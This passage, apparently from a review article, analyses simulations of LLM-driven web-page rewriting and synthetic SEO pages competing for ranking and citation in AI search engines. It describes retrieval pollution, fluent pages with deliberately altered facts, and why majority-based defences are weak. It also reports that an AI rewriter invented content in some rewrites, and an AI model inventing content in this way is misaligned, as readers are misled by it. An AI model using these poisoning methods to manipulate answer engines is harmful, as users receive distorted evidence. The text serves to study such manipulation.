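The judge scored each page from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness and usefulness, and quality is the average of the three scores. Alignment is the rank correlation between a page's quality and how closely it matches the winners' profile. An alignment of 1 would mean that the pages that match best are always the best pages, and 0 would mean that matching the profile doesn't help predict quality.

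| Domain | Quality, start | Quality, round 20 | Alignment, start | Round 5 | Round 15 | Round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 3.514 | 3.621 | 0.110 | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.063 |
| Video games | 2.270 | 2.226 | 0.129 | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.062 |
| Books | 3.018 | 2.838 | 0.022 | 0.038 | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| Web | 2.913 | 2.833 | 0.202 | 0.110 | 0.077 | 0.095 |
| News | 2.195 | 2.190 | 0.164 | 0.108 | 0.191 | 0.060 |
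| Debate | 3.032 | 3.029 | 0.104 | 0.034 | 0.054 | 0.039 |

Alignment fell in all six domains, by 0.068 on average. Quality barely changed, dropping by 0.03 points on average. It rose in retail and fell noticeably only in books. Looking like a winner became a poorer sign of being a good page. This resembles Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim for it.

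The finding casts doubt on the publishers' game's assumption that a page closer to the query is always more useful. If that were true here, pages in every domain would have improved as their owners made them more like the winning pages.

But the effect is small and the evidence for it is shaky. Even at the start, the highest correlation was 0.2, so the winners' profile was never much of a guide to quality. Alignment also rose and fell between rounds, and news would have shown an improvement if the simulation had stopped at round 15. The measure also captures resemblance to a five-feature profile that changes every round, not a page's actual rank.

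Gao and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, the pages stayed frozen while the ranking continued, and the similarity between pages didn't change. The paper reports no alignment figures for this control, which would have shown how much alignment varies by chance. In the second, the rewriter targeted randomly chosen features. Alignment changed by +0.001 in retail, +0.014 in debate and −0.036 in news, compared with −0.047, −0.065 and −0.104 in the main runs. Gao and colleagues conclude that the drift is associated with adapting to the ranker's preferences, not with repeated rewriting in general.

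The direction of the difference supports them, but the main runs and the control started at different levels. In debate, alignment before any rewriting was 0.104 in the main runs and 0.009 in the control. It ended at 0.039 in the main runs and 0.023 in the control. The initial gap of almost 0.1 is larger than the effect the control is meant to isolate.

The stable quality scores may also hide some errors. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, audited 3,472 rewrites and found invented content in 3.4% of them. Gao and colleagues note that this problem didn't get worse over time, but the audit compares each rewrite only with the version just before it, so it counts an invention once even if it stays on the page through later rewrites. A page that never wins goes through about six rewrites in 20 rounds. If each rewrite has a 3.4% chance of adding an invention, about 18% of such pages would contain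 at least one by the end. A judge that only reads the page may not detect these inventions. Its scores correlated moderately (0.58) with people's scores on a sample of 60 pages.

Unlike the competing agents' texts, these pages didn't converge, and their average similarity changed by at most 0.014 in any domain. The agents could read and copy the winning texts, whereas the rewriter here received only targets for a few features and had to keep each page's own facts. Whether owners publish the same page may therefore depend on how they imitate, as well as on the ranking rule.

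### Synthetic pages crowding out their sources

Owners can also compete by publishing more pages. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, started with 1,000 questions and ten Google results for each. In each of 20 rounds, they added one synthetic page per question. A small model, GPT-5-nano, compiled each page from a random selection of the original ten, with instructions to write like an SEO specialist. By the end, synthetic pages made up two thirds of the pool. One version of the search step ranked pages with BM25, a standard word-matching formula, and the other with a language model. The engine read the top ten.

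| Synthetic share of the pool | Share of top ten (BM25 / model) | Share of citations (BM25 / model) | Correct answers (BM25 / model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 68.2% / 68.4% |
| 33% | 43% / 45% | 56% / 53% | 69.5% / 70.2% |
| 50% | 68% / 76% | 77% / 79% | 69.1% / 70.9% |
| 67% | 81% / 80% | 87% / 82% | 67.7% / 70.2% |

Synthetic pages came to dominate the evidence, while the accuracy of the answers hardly changed. Yu and colleagues call this state "deceptively healthy", because someone who monitored only accuracy would not notice the shift to synthetic pages.

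Much of the takeover was due to the number of synthetic pages. With 20 synthetic pages and ten originals, choosing at random would make two thirds of the top ten synthetic on average. The rankers also favoured synthetic pages, which were about twice as likely as originals to reach the top ten. This preference may have been reasonable, since the researchers found that 67% of the synthetic pages contained the correct answer, compared with 52% of the originals, presumably because each synthetic page combined several sources.

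The harm is that eight pages in the top ten may all repeat the same few sources while looking like independent confirmation. This matters for defences that rely on a majority of passages, because a false claim from one original could reach a majority if it appeared in several synthetic pages. Yu and colleagues infer this loss of diversity from the synthetic share and don't measure it directly.

In a second scenario, the added pages were fluent but contained deliberately altered names and numbers. With BM25, they made up between 14% and 24% of the top ten results, while the model-based ranker excluded almost all of them. The model that wrote the answers cited hardly any of them with either ranker, but accuracy with BM25 still fell from 68.2% to 65.6%. The false pages were never adapted to the ranker, so this test is much easier for a search system than attacks in which the attacker keeps revising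 a page until it works.

### Traffic, changing rankers and sites that close

All these studies score owners by places, wins, words or citations, and none records visits or sales. This matters especially for the prisoner's dilemma, which depends on comparing the gain from a rewrite with its cost. A gain of 0.36 places could be worth a lot to a shop selling expensive laptops and nothing to a news site whose readers don't click. Real owners would also struggle to notice such a small gain, whereas the simulated agents know their exact rank after every round.

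The ranker stays the same within each simulation except Xu and colleagues', where the engine updates its defence. Results from Mordo and colleagues suggest how much a change would matter. Their best agent won 60% of rounds under the ranking function it had trained on, but only 27% to 29% under three others. An agent trained on a different function kept more of its advantage, winning 44% to 58% of rounds under functions it had not trained on. ChatGPT's pattern of citations changes considerably within ten weeks, so an owner's optimiser might need frequent retraining, which would raise the cost of competing and favour large sites. Such changes might also prevent pages from settling as the agents' texts did.

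No simulated site ever closes. An agent that loses all 30 rounds still submits a text in every one, and each page in CHASE stays in the pool whether or not anyone cites it. In the last round of the BM25 simulation, the original pages received 13% of the citations, down from 100%. A site whose income came entirely from those citations would have lost 87% of it and would probably have stopped publishing, as the model of Wu and colleagues suggests. But in the simulation the ten originals stay available and unchanged, and the synthetic pages keep drawing on them. The stable accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how good the answers would be once the originals had gone out of date or disappeared.
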